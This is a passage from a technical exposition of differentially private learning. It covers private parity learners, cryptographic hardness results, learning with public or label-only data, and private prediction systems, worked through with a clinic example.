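A parity function returns whether the sum of certain input bits is odd. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues designed an efficient private learner for these functions that solves linear equations instead of working from averages. For inputs of k bits, let r be the k-bit string with a 1 at each position the function sums. Each labeled example gives an equation modulo 2 in the bits of r. For instance, the input 110 with label 1 gives r₁ + r₂ = 1. The learner refuses to answer with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it keeps each example with probability ε/4, solves the resulting equations by Gaussian elimination and publishes a random solution, or refuses if there is none.

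Unlike the largest-positive rule, this learner can safely use a random subset, because a new equation that leaves any solutions removes at most half of them. If one solution r satisfies the new equation and another solution s violates it, then adding r + s to any solution of the old equations gives another solution of them, but reverses whether the new equation holds. This pairs each remaining solution with a removed one, so exactly half remain.

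For k = 3, the examples (110, 1) and (011, 1) leave two solutions, 101 and 010. The example (111, 0) then rules out 010.

Now suppose the learner would publish a certain solution with probability q if it left Ruth's example out. If it keeps her example, this probability is at most 2q. Overall it is therefore at most 2pq + (1 − p)q = (1 + p)q. If another patient replaces Ruth, the probability is still at least (1 − p)q, because the learner leaves the new example out with probability 1 − p. The ratio is at most

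(1 + p)/(1 − p).

At ε = 1 this is 1.67, well below the permitted 2.72.

If Ruth's example is (101, 1), its equation r₁ + r₃ = 1 contradicts the first two, which add up to r₁ + r₃ = 0. A learner that refused only when its equations had no solution would never refuse without her example, so a refusal would reveal that the sample contained a record like hers. The built-in refusals limit this leak, because with them her record raises the overall probability of refusal by a factor of at most 1 + p, or 1.25.

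The learner is accurate with probability at least 1/2 − β′ if

n ≥ (8/(εα)) · (k ln 2 + ln(1/β′)).

For 100-bit inputs, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and β′ = 0.05, this gives 80 · (69.3 + 3.0), or 5,785 examples. The learner keeps about 1,446 of them, twice as many as it needs to rule out all the inaccurate functions. Solving that many equations in 100 unknowns takes a computer a fraction of a second. The exponential mechanism would need only 1,838 examples, but going through all 2^100 functions at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

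A success probability of 45 percent is too low for a PAC learner, so the clinic runs the procedure on six separate blocks of patients. The probability that all six runs fail is below 3 percent. The clinic then estimates the error of each resulting classifier on further patients, adds noise to the estimates and publishes the classifier that appears best. Each patient belongs to only one block, so the extra runs do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

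No statistical query learner can learn parities this efficiently. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues cite a proof that, on k-bit inputs, such a learner fails, whatever its computing time, if it asks at most 2^(k/3) queries with a tolerance of at least 2^(−k/3). For 100 bits, it would fail even with ten billion averages, each accurate to one part in ten billion. Local learners therefore need exponentially many people to learn parities.

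Parities also show that learning privately differs from learning with noisy labels. If each label is wrong with some fixed probability, nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities, and several encryption schemes rely on none existing. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm that takes only slightly less than exponential time.

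A variant of parity shows how interaction helps in the local model. For half of the inputs, the label reveals one bit of the secret string r. For the other half, the label is the parity defined by r, and a second secret bit determines whether all of these labels are flipped. A local learner with two rounds of questions can find r in the first round and use it in the second to ask about the other secret bit. A learner with only one round must choose its questions before it knows r, and needs exponentially many people.

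### Encrypted thresholds

Essentially all the classes with known efficient learners could be learned using statistical queries or by solving linear equations, so Kasiviswanathan and colleagues asked whether every efficiently learnable class also has an efficient private learner. Bun and Zhandry (2015) showed in *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning* that some efficiently learnable class has no efficient private learner if a certain kind of encryption exists.

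The class consists of threshold functions on encrypted levels. With order-revealing encryption, anyone can tell which of two encrypted numbers is larger, but no efficient algorithm can learn anything else about them. The largest-positive rule still works because it only compares levels. Its classifier contains one patient's encrypted level and compares new levels with it. The private threshold learners described earlier fail because they need the leading bits of the levels or have to halve the scale.

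*Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) gives a short proof that every efficient private learner fails on this problem. The proof uses a sample of n patients with random encrypted levels, sorted by level, with the true cut-off in the middle of the scale. An accurate learner must treat low and high levels differently, so at some patient's level, the probability of predicting label 1 changes by an amount of order 1/n. Because the learner is private, a noticeable change must remain there even when that patient's record is removed. But without that record, the levels just below and just above the patient's compare the same way with every example in the sample. A learner that still treats them differently has extracted more from the encrypted levels than their order, and can be used to break the encryption.

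Comparisons must be consistent even for malformed encryptions, because a PAC learner must succeed on every distribution, including one made up of them. Bun and Zhandry achieve this by attaching to each encrypted number a proof that it is a valid encryption. The order-revealing schemes they start from rely on heavy cryptographic tools such as program obfuscation. The result concerns only computing time, because the exponential mechanism can still learn the class privately from a moderate number of examples.

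### Online and private learners

If computing time does not matter, the privately learnable classes are the same as the online learnable ones. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) shows that this equivalence fails for efficient learners, by describing a class with an efficient private learner but no efficient online learner. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption and much weaker than Bun and Zhandry's.

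The class uses long sequences of strings, each with a label. From any string, it is easy to compute all later strings and their labels, but hard to compute earlier ones. An adversary in the online game presents a sequence backwards, so an efficient learner can only guess each label. An ordinary PAC learner takes the earliest string in its sample and computes forward from it. This correctly labels all but about 1/n of the population, but the classifier it publishes contains one patient's string.

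Bun's private learner first uses an interior point algorithm to choose a position that comes after a small share of the examples. It then computes the string at that position from each of the earlier examples. In the realizable case, these computations all produce the same string, and the learner can release it using a stability test because no single example determines it.

Bun, Cohen and Desai proved the opposite gap, again using encrypted thresholds, by constructing a class that has an efficient online learner but no efficient private one. To run efficiently, the online learner uses binary search, so it must find the approximate middle of an interval, which the order of the numbers alone does not reveal. Their encryption therefore also reveals, for any three numbers in increasing order, whether the first gap is much smaller than the second. This lets the online learner rule out a constant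 fraction of the cut-offs with each mistake, but it is not enough for an efficient private learner. The proof assumes a form of encryption about as powerful as program obfuscation, a lower bound on the size of circuits for certain hard problems, and a type of zero-knowledge proof.

### Linear equations with any numbers

The parity learner relies on arithmetic modulo 2. With real numbers, one new equation can reduce a line of solutions to a single point, so choosing a solution at random gives no privacy. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *On Differentially Private Linear Algebra*, gave the first efficient private method that works in any number system with division. The method cannot always satisfy every equation, because one person's equation may make the system unsolvable.

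The method first turns equations into vectors and looks for a subspace that contains most of them. It goes through the vectors in order, adding each one to a set if it is linearly independent of those already in the set. It then removes this set and repeats until no vectors remain. Suppose 999 patients have vectors on one line and Ruth's vector lies off it. The first set contains Ruth's vector and one other, so it spans a plane. Each of the remaining 998 sets contains a single vector and spans the line. Without Ruth, there would be 999 sets, all spanning the line.

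In general, removing one vector changes these counts for at most two subspaces, each by one. A vector from a later set may take its place, the gap this leaves may be filled from a still later set, and so on until one set becomes smaller. The algorithm goes through the dimensions from highest to lowest and publishes the first subspace whose noisy count exceeds a cut-off. For three measurements, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the cut-off is about 312, so the algorithm skips Ruth's plane and publishes the line.

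With m unknowns, a solution of the published system satisfies all but about (m²/ε) · ln(m/δ) of the original equations. Moran and Yan's solver needs only a number of equations proportional to m, but they do not show that it is efficient.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with m measurements, each training example gives a linear inequality that the weights and cut-off should satisfy. Each violated inequality is a training mistake, so an efficient private algorithm for solving linear inequalities leads to an efficient private learner.

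Kaplan and colleagues start from the perceptron, an old method that repeatedly corrects the weights using a violated inequality. Their private version instead uses a noisy average of all the violated inequalities. One patient has little influence on this average as long as many inequalities are violated. Once only a few remain, the noise can no longer hide one patient's influence, so the algorithm stops and leaves those inequalities violated.

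The time this takes depends on the margin ρ, which measures how much room the inequalities leave for a solution. The basic perceptron needs at most 1/ρ² corrections, which is 100 for ρ = 0.1 but a trillion for ρ = 10^(−6). Rescaling the problem between rounds of corrections makes the number of rounds grow only with log(1/ρ). *Solving Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (Ene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to choose the rescaling with much less noise. If the solver leaves k inequalities violated, a learner needs about k/α examples to keep the training error at α. The table shows how the number of examples grows with m, ignoring logarithmic factors and the other parameters.

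| Learner | With a margin | Without a margin | Known to be efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | m⁵ | m⁹ | yes |
| Ene and colleagues | m² | m⁴ | yes |
| Karni and Tsfadia | not needed | m^2.5 | no |

With ten measurements and no margin, Ene and colleagues' improvement is a factor of 100,000. If the margin is large, the number of examples need not depend on m, according to a result by Nguyễn and colleagues that Karni and Tsfadia cite. Without a margin, the efficient methods depend on the logarithm of the largest number in the data, while Karni and Tsfadia's learner depends only on that number's log-star. They leave open whether an efficient learner can achieve log-star dependence.

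All these learners assume that some linear classifier fits the whole population. If this assumption is dropped, as in the agnostic setting, learning linear classifiers is computationally hard even without privacy, unless the learner can assume something about the inputs. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. This also avoids the impossibility result for real-valued inputs, which applies to learners that must succeed on every distribution. Only accuracy depends on the Gaussian assumption, and the privacy guarantee holds for all samples.

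Their improper learner fits a polynomial to the labels with a private optimization method, then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a cut-off for the polynomial's value. If the polynomial has D coefficients, the learner needs about

D/α² + D/(εα)

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it is no larger than the first whenever ε is at least α. However, the degree of the polynomial is a constant times 1/α². Even if that constant were 1, ten measurements and α = 0.1 would require about 47 trillion coefficients.

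Racca and colleagues also give a much faster learner with a weaker guarantee. Its error is at most C · OPT + α, where C is a fixed constant. It needs only about m/α² + m/(εα) examples, runs in time polynomial in m and 1/α, and outputs a linear classifier.

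## Learning with public data, with only labels protected, or without releasing the classifier

Racca and colleagues get around the impossibility result by assuming Gaussian inputs. A clinic may also get around it if some of its inputs are public, if it needs to protect only the diagnoses, or if it answers questions without publishing a classifier. Diagnosing scurvy with a cut-off that can be any real number is a good test case. Without privacy, 37 patients are enough for an error of 10 percent with a failure probability of 5 percent, but no private PAC learner exists for this class of thresholds.

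### Some public inputs

Suppose the clinic also has the vitamin C levels of volunteers who agreed to publication, but does not know which of them have scurvy. *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (Alon, Bassily and Moran, 2019) studies learners that may use public inputs from the same population and must protect only the private sample. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer introduced this setting in 2013.

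Threshold functions can label the 220 public levels in only 221 ways, so the learner replaces the infinite class with a finite list containing one function for each way. This list does not depend on any patient's record, so the exponential mechanism can choose a function from it with pure privacy.

The true function is probably not on the list, but some candidate agrees with it on every public level, so the two cut-offs lie between the same neighbouring public levels. The candidate's error is at most 2 percent if there is a public level both in the 2 percent of the population directly below the true cut-off and in the 2 percent directly above it. With 220 public levels, this happens with probability above 97.5 percent. A calculation like the one for finite classes then shows that 345 private records are enough at ε = 1 for an error of 10 percent and a failure probability of 5 percent. The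 exponential mechanism needed 252 records for a scale with only 1,001 thresholds.

For a class of VC dimension v, Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways to label u public inputs to (eu/v)^v. In the agnostic setting, Alon, Bassily and Moran show that it is enough to have

u = O((v ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))/α)

public inputs without labels and

n = O((v ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)) · max{1/α², 1/(εα)})

private examples. A learner with only public data would need about v/α² labelled examples, so the private records reduce the public sample by a factor of about 1/α. In the realizable case, about v/α labelled public examples would be enough by themselves. There the method helps only because the public inputs need no labels.

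The same paper proves that an agnostic learner for a class of infinite Littlestone dimension needs at least on the order of 1/α public examples, even if they are labelled. Suppose a learner for real-valued thresholds uses u public examples. We mix the real population with a dummy one whose labels are coin tosses, so that real people make up only 1/(100u) of the mixture. With probability at least 99 percent, a public sample from this mixture contains no real person, so we can use only dummy examples as the public sample and the learner will rarely behave differently. Every classifier mislabels about half of the dummy examples, so the learner's excess error of α can only come from the real people, and its error on them is at most 100uα. If 100uα were 1/16 or less, we would have a private threshold learner that needs no public data, which is impossible, so u must be greater than 1/(1600α).

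So the number of public examples, u, must exceed 1/(1600α). Because the constant is small, this argument shows only that an error of 0.01 percent requires at least seven public examples. But the bound matches the upper bound's dependence on 1/α up to a logarithmic factor. Under pure privacy, Alon, Bassily and Moran prove that every class either has a private learner that needs no public data or requires on the order of 1/α public examples.

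The inputs have to be public. According to *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022), private learning of thresholds on the real line remains impossible if the learner must also protect its unlabelled inputs, however many it has. Public inputs also help with replicability. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) shows that two teams sharing a few public unlabelled inputs can replicably learn every ordinarily learnable class, though the number of examples they need roughly squares.

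Volunteers may differ from patients. If no volunteer has a level between 60 and 100, the learner has only one candidate cut-off in that range. The patients' records remain protected, but the classifier may be poor.

### A known or restricted population

A clinic that already knows how vitamin C levels are distributed needs no volunteers. It can divide the population by level into 25 groups of 4 percent each and put a candidate cut-off in the middle of each group. At most 2 percent of the population then lies between any possible cut-off and the nearest candidate. The exponential mechanism needs 236 patients for the same accuracy at ε = 1.

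A cover is a finite list of functions that includes an approximation, with error at most α, to every function in the class. If the data distribution is known, a class of VC dimension v has a cover whose size has a logarithm of order v ln(1/α). Alon, Bassily and Moran conclude that private learning in this case takes roughly as many examples as ordinary learning.

Chaudhuri and Hsu (2011), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*, replace exact knowledge of the distribution with a reference distribution that the designer chooses without looking at the sensitive data. The number of examples their learner needs depends on how close the reference is to the true distribution. A bad guess affects accuracy but not privacy. For instance, a clinic that assumes levels are spread evenly from 0 to 200 would put its 25 candidate cut-offs at 4, 12, 20 and so on, up to 196. For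 the earlier population, which is split between levels 83 and 84, every one of these cut-offs mislabels half the people.

Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, ask which sets of possible populations allow private learning. Their condition requires one base distribution P₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(s) approaching 0 as s does, such that every allowed distribution P satisfies

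P(A) ≤ ρ(P₀(A)) for every set of inputs A.

In words, a set of inputs that is very rare under P₀ must be rare in every allowed population. Two classifiers that almost always agree under P₀ then almost always agree in all of them, so one cover is enough. The resulting learner satisfies pure privacy, works in the agnostic setting and needs

n = O((v ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))/α² + v ln(1/s)/(εα))

examples, where ρ(s) = α.

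The number of patients needed grows slowly as the reference distribution P₀ becomes less accurate. If the clinic knows only that no range of levels is more than 100 times as common among its patients as under P₀, it needs 2,500 candidate cut-offs instead of 25, but in the realizable case the number of patients rises only from 236 to 411.

Blanchard and colleagues also state a converse: every class of threshold functions, for every ordering of the inputs, can be learned privately only if this condition holds. If it fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which can hold at least some fixed share of an allowed population, and threshold functions on these regions recreate the infinite scale. However, this reasoning works only when populations are spread over many regions at once. If everyone in each allowed population has the same level, no base distribution satisfies the condition,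 yet a learner can use a noisy count to estimate the majority label and publish that label for all levels.

A designer can also give up a fixed sample size and require the learner to work for every distribution. *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* constructs such private learners for a broad family of input spaces, including the real line. As the sample grows, their error approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution. But no sample size is enough for all populations, so the clinic cannot tell in advance how many patients it needs.

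### Protecting only the labels

Patients may want to keep their diagnoses private but care less about the demographic and clinical data used to predict them, an example given in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025). For such cases, label privacy applies the inequality that defines differential privacy only to samples that differ in one person's label.

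The patients' own levels can then serve as the public inputs. The clinic uses the levels of 220 patients to list 221 candidate cut-offs, and the records of another 345 to choose one with the exponential mechanism. So 565 patients are enough for real-valued thresholds. The same method works for every class of finite VC dimension, and the number of examples it needs depends on v, not on the Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension mattered under full privacy because the learner had to hide where on the scale its examples lay, which label privacy doesn't require.

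Protecting only the labels can still increase the number of examples a learner needs. Chaudhuri and Hsu proved a lower bound for label-private learners, and group privacy gives a simple one. Suppose the class shatters v inputs, a share 4α of the population is spread evenly over v − 1 of them, and everyone else has the remaining input. A fair coin toss determines the label of each of the v − 1 rare inputs. If a rare input occurs k times in the sample, then under pure privacy a learner gets its label wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(kε)), as in the bound on the informed adversary. To be wrong about only a quarter of the rare inputs, the learner needs at least 1.1/ε examples of each on average. The sample must therefore have on the order of v/(εα) examples.

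Label privacy protects only the labels, not the rest of the record. If the clinic places its candidate cut-offs at patients' levels, the published cut-off may be Ruth's exact level of 83.417, which shows that she took part. The definition even allows the clinic to publish all the levels with the classifier. Anyone could then enter Ruth's level into the classifier and get a prediction of her diagnosis. Under full privacy, they would first have to find her level elsewhere. Label privacy also gives no protection when taking part is itself revealing, as in a study that admits only patients with scurvy.

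How much accuracy a clinic gains by exposing the inputs depends on the problem. Zhao and colleagues consider populations in which the probability of disease changes gradually with the measurements and people are spread over the whole input space. If the clinic holds the records, protecting only the labels reduces the excess error by at most a constant factor compared with protecting everything. Real-valued thresholds, however, can be learned only if the inputs are left unprotected. The results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues' assumptions already remove the obstacle that makes thresholds impossible to learn when everything is protected.

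The gain is much larger in the local model. Suppose the probability of disease changes at a bounded rate and we assume nothing about how many patients are borderline cases. With ten measurements per patient, halving the excess error takes about 4,100 times as many patients if they randomize only their labels, and about 4.2 million times as many if they also randomize the measurements.

### Answering queries instead of publishing a classifier

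A web form alone does not protect Ruth, because users can work out the cut-off from its answers. In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) therefore require the answers themselves to be differentially private. They start with a system that answers a single query.

The clinic splits its sample into blocks and trains an ordinary classifier on each. When someone submits a level, every classifier votes for label 0 or 1, and the exponential mechanism uses the votes to choose the label. Replacing a patient changes at most one vote. The classifiers can even be trained with the largest-positive rule, because nobody sees their cut-offs.

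For real-valued thresholds at ε = 1, 16 blocks of 324 patients are enough to keep the total error below 10 percent with probability at least 95 percent, however fine the scale. With that probability, every block's classifier has an error of at most 2 percent, so at most 8 percent of the population are misclassified by more than four of the 16 classifiers. For everyone else, the correct label leads by at least eight votes, and the mechanism picks the wrong one with a probability of at most 1.8 percent. The two bounds add up to 9.8 percent.

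In general, this method needs v/(εα) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and Feldman prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even if δ is as large as ε/3. For thresholds, they give a better algorithm, which needs only about 1,300 patients for an average error of 10 percent. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for the label 1 and goes through the examples below the submitted level in increasing order. Each label 1 raises the probability by a factor of roughly e^ε and each label 0 lowers it, but the algorithm keeps it from getting too close to 0 or 1. It then answers 1 with the final probability and 0 otherwise.

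In the agnostic setting, good classifiers from different blocks may disagree on many inputs, so a majority vote can be less accurate than any one of them. Dwork and Feldman's agnostic method needs about v/(εα³) examples. Li and colleagues lowered this to about v/(εα) + v/α², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their result settles a question Dwork and Feldman left open. With v = 10, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the omitted factors, the number of examples falls from 100 million to 110,000.

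### Many queries

Each answer adds to the privacy loss. The combined ε of Q answers grows like √Q, so a clinic needs about 100 times as many patients to answer 10,000 queries as it would to answer one with the same total ε.

With public inputs, a clinic can stop this growth. In *Model-Agnostic Private Learning*, Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta use private votes to label a limited number of public inputs, then train an ordinary learner on them. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the clinic can publish the resulting classifier and people can use it as often as they like.

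A private system that relies only on its training sample needs at least as many examples to answer an unlimited number of queries as a private learner needs. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) proves this by turning any such system into a learner. If there are finitely many possible points, someone can submit each one and record the answers, which together form a classifier. If the system changes its classifier over time, they can submit points in random order for long enough and keep one randomly chosen answer for each point. On average, the resulting classifier is as accurate as the ones the system used. Such a system therefore needs at least on the order of log* T examples for thresholds on T points, and it cannot exist for thresholds on the real line.

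Naor and colleagues get the new information from the queries. People who ask about their own levels come from the same population as the patients, so their queries are fresh unlabeled inputs. In each round, the system splits its current sample into r blocks of about v examples, which lets it answer about r² queries. It then relabels those queries so that some function in the class fits them all, and uses them as the sample for the next round.

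A sample of n examples thus produces a new sample of about (n/v)² examples, which is larger if n exceeds v². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if v = 10, an initial sample of 200 patients leads to samples of 400, then 1,600, then 25,600. With only 50 patients, the next sample would have 25 examples. The system halves its error target in every round, so the mistakes in its own labels do not build up.

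Later answers now depend on earlier queries, which makes those queries sensitive too. If Karl's doctor submits his level, someone who asks about similar levels the next day might learn something about Karl. Naor and colleagues therefore require everything other users see to be differentially private with respect to both Karl's query and the training sample. Only Karl's doctor sees the answer to his query. This privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses all the other queries in response to earlier answers, but the answers are accurate only if the queries come from the same population as the training sample.

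The initial sample is of order v², up to logarithmic factors, and for thresholds its size does not depend on the scale, even when that is infinite. The sample is far too large to be practical, because the formula for its size contains a constant above ten billion. The method also runs efficiently for the encrypted thresholds of Bun and Zhandry, which no efficient private learner can learn. The method may even memorize records, because its classifiers stay inside the system.

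An attacker could spoil later answers by submitting misleading queries. Naor and colleagues suggest collecting fresh unlabelled inputs instead of relying on the queries. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) makes resistance to such attacks part of the definition.

### Letting a close vote narrow the choice

*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) handles queries that do not come from the population. Its method answers a limited number Q of queries and protects the training sample but not the queries. A lopsided vote reveals almost nothing about any one patient. A procedure called BetweenThresholds therefore compares a noisy vote with two noisy limits and uses a substantial amount of the privacy budget only when the vote falls between them, so the method must keep close votes rare.

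Suppose the blocks' cut-offs range from 80 to 110 and someone asks about level 95, on which the blocks are evenly split. The system answers with a coin toss and from then on makes every block use the cut-off 95. This cut-off fits nearly all of the sample because it lies between cut-offs that each did so. The blocks now agree on every level, so no later vote is close. On an infinite scale, no private algorithm can find such an interior point, one between the lowest and highest cut-offs, from the training data alone, but here the person asking supplied it.

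The method extends to linear classifiers on m measurements. After each close vote, the system keeps only the classifiers whose boundary passes through the submitted point. At most m + 1 close votes can occur before a single classifier remains, even if an adversary chooses each point after seeing the previous answers.

For other classes, Yan assumes that an adversary fixes all the queries in advance but reveals them one at a time. After a close vote, the system again answers by tossing a coin and drops every function that disagrees with that answer. A class of VC dimension v can label Q queries in at most about Q^v ways, and each coin toss has at least an even chance of removing half or more of the remaining labelings. After about v log Q close votes, all remaining functions agree on the rest of the queries. A wrong guess does limited damage because at least one block's classifier gave the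 same label and fitted the data well.

The table compares these new bounds, in the last two rows, with earlier ones that Yan lists. It omits constants, smaller factors and the other parameters.

| How the queries arise | Are queries protected? | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary chooses them one at a time | no | v·√Q |
| An adversary reveals them all at the start | no | v·log Q |
| They come from the population | no | v^1.5 |
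| They come from the population | yes | v² |
| An adversary fixes them but reveals them one at a time | no | v^3.5 · log^3.5 Q |
| An adversary chooses them one at a time, for linear classifiers | no | m^5.5 · log Q |

For thresholds, where m = 1, the growth with log Q is a large improvement. The bound for general classes helps only when there are a huge number of queries, because even at v = 1, log^3.5 Q is smaller than √Q only above about 80 billion queries. It is still unknown whether a system can answer adaptive queries for every class with a sample that grows only as a power of log Q, or whether it can also protect adversarial queries.

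*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) uses a weaker guarantee than differential privacy and bounds an attacker's success after up to a million queries. (PAC privacy is distinct from PAC learning.) The system adds noise to its answers to limit their mutual information with the secret sample. It chooses the amount of noise for each query by comparing the predictions of models trained on different possible samples. This works with any supervised learning algorithm, but the guarantee, unlike that of differential privacy, depends on an assumed distribution for the secret sample.
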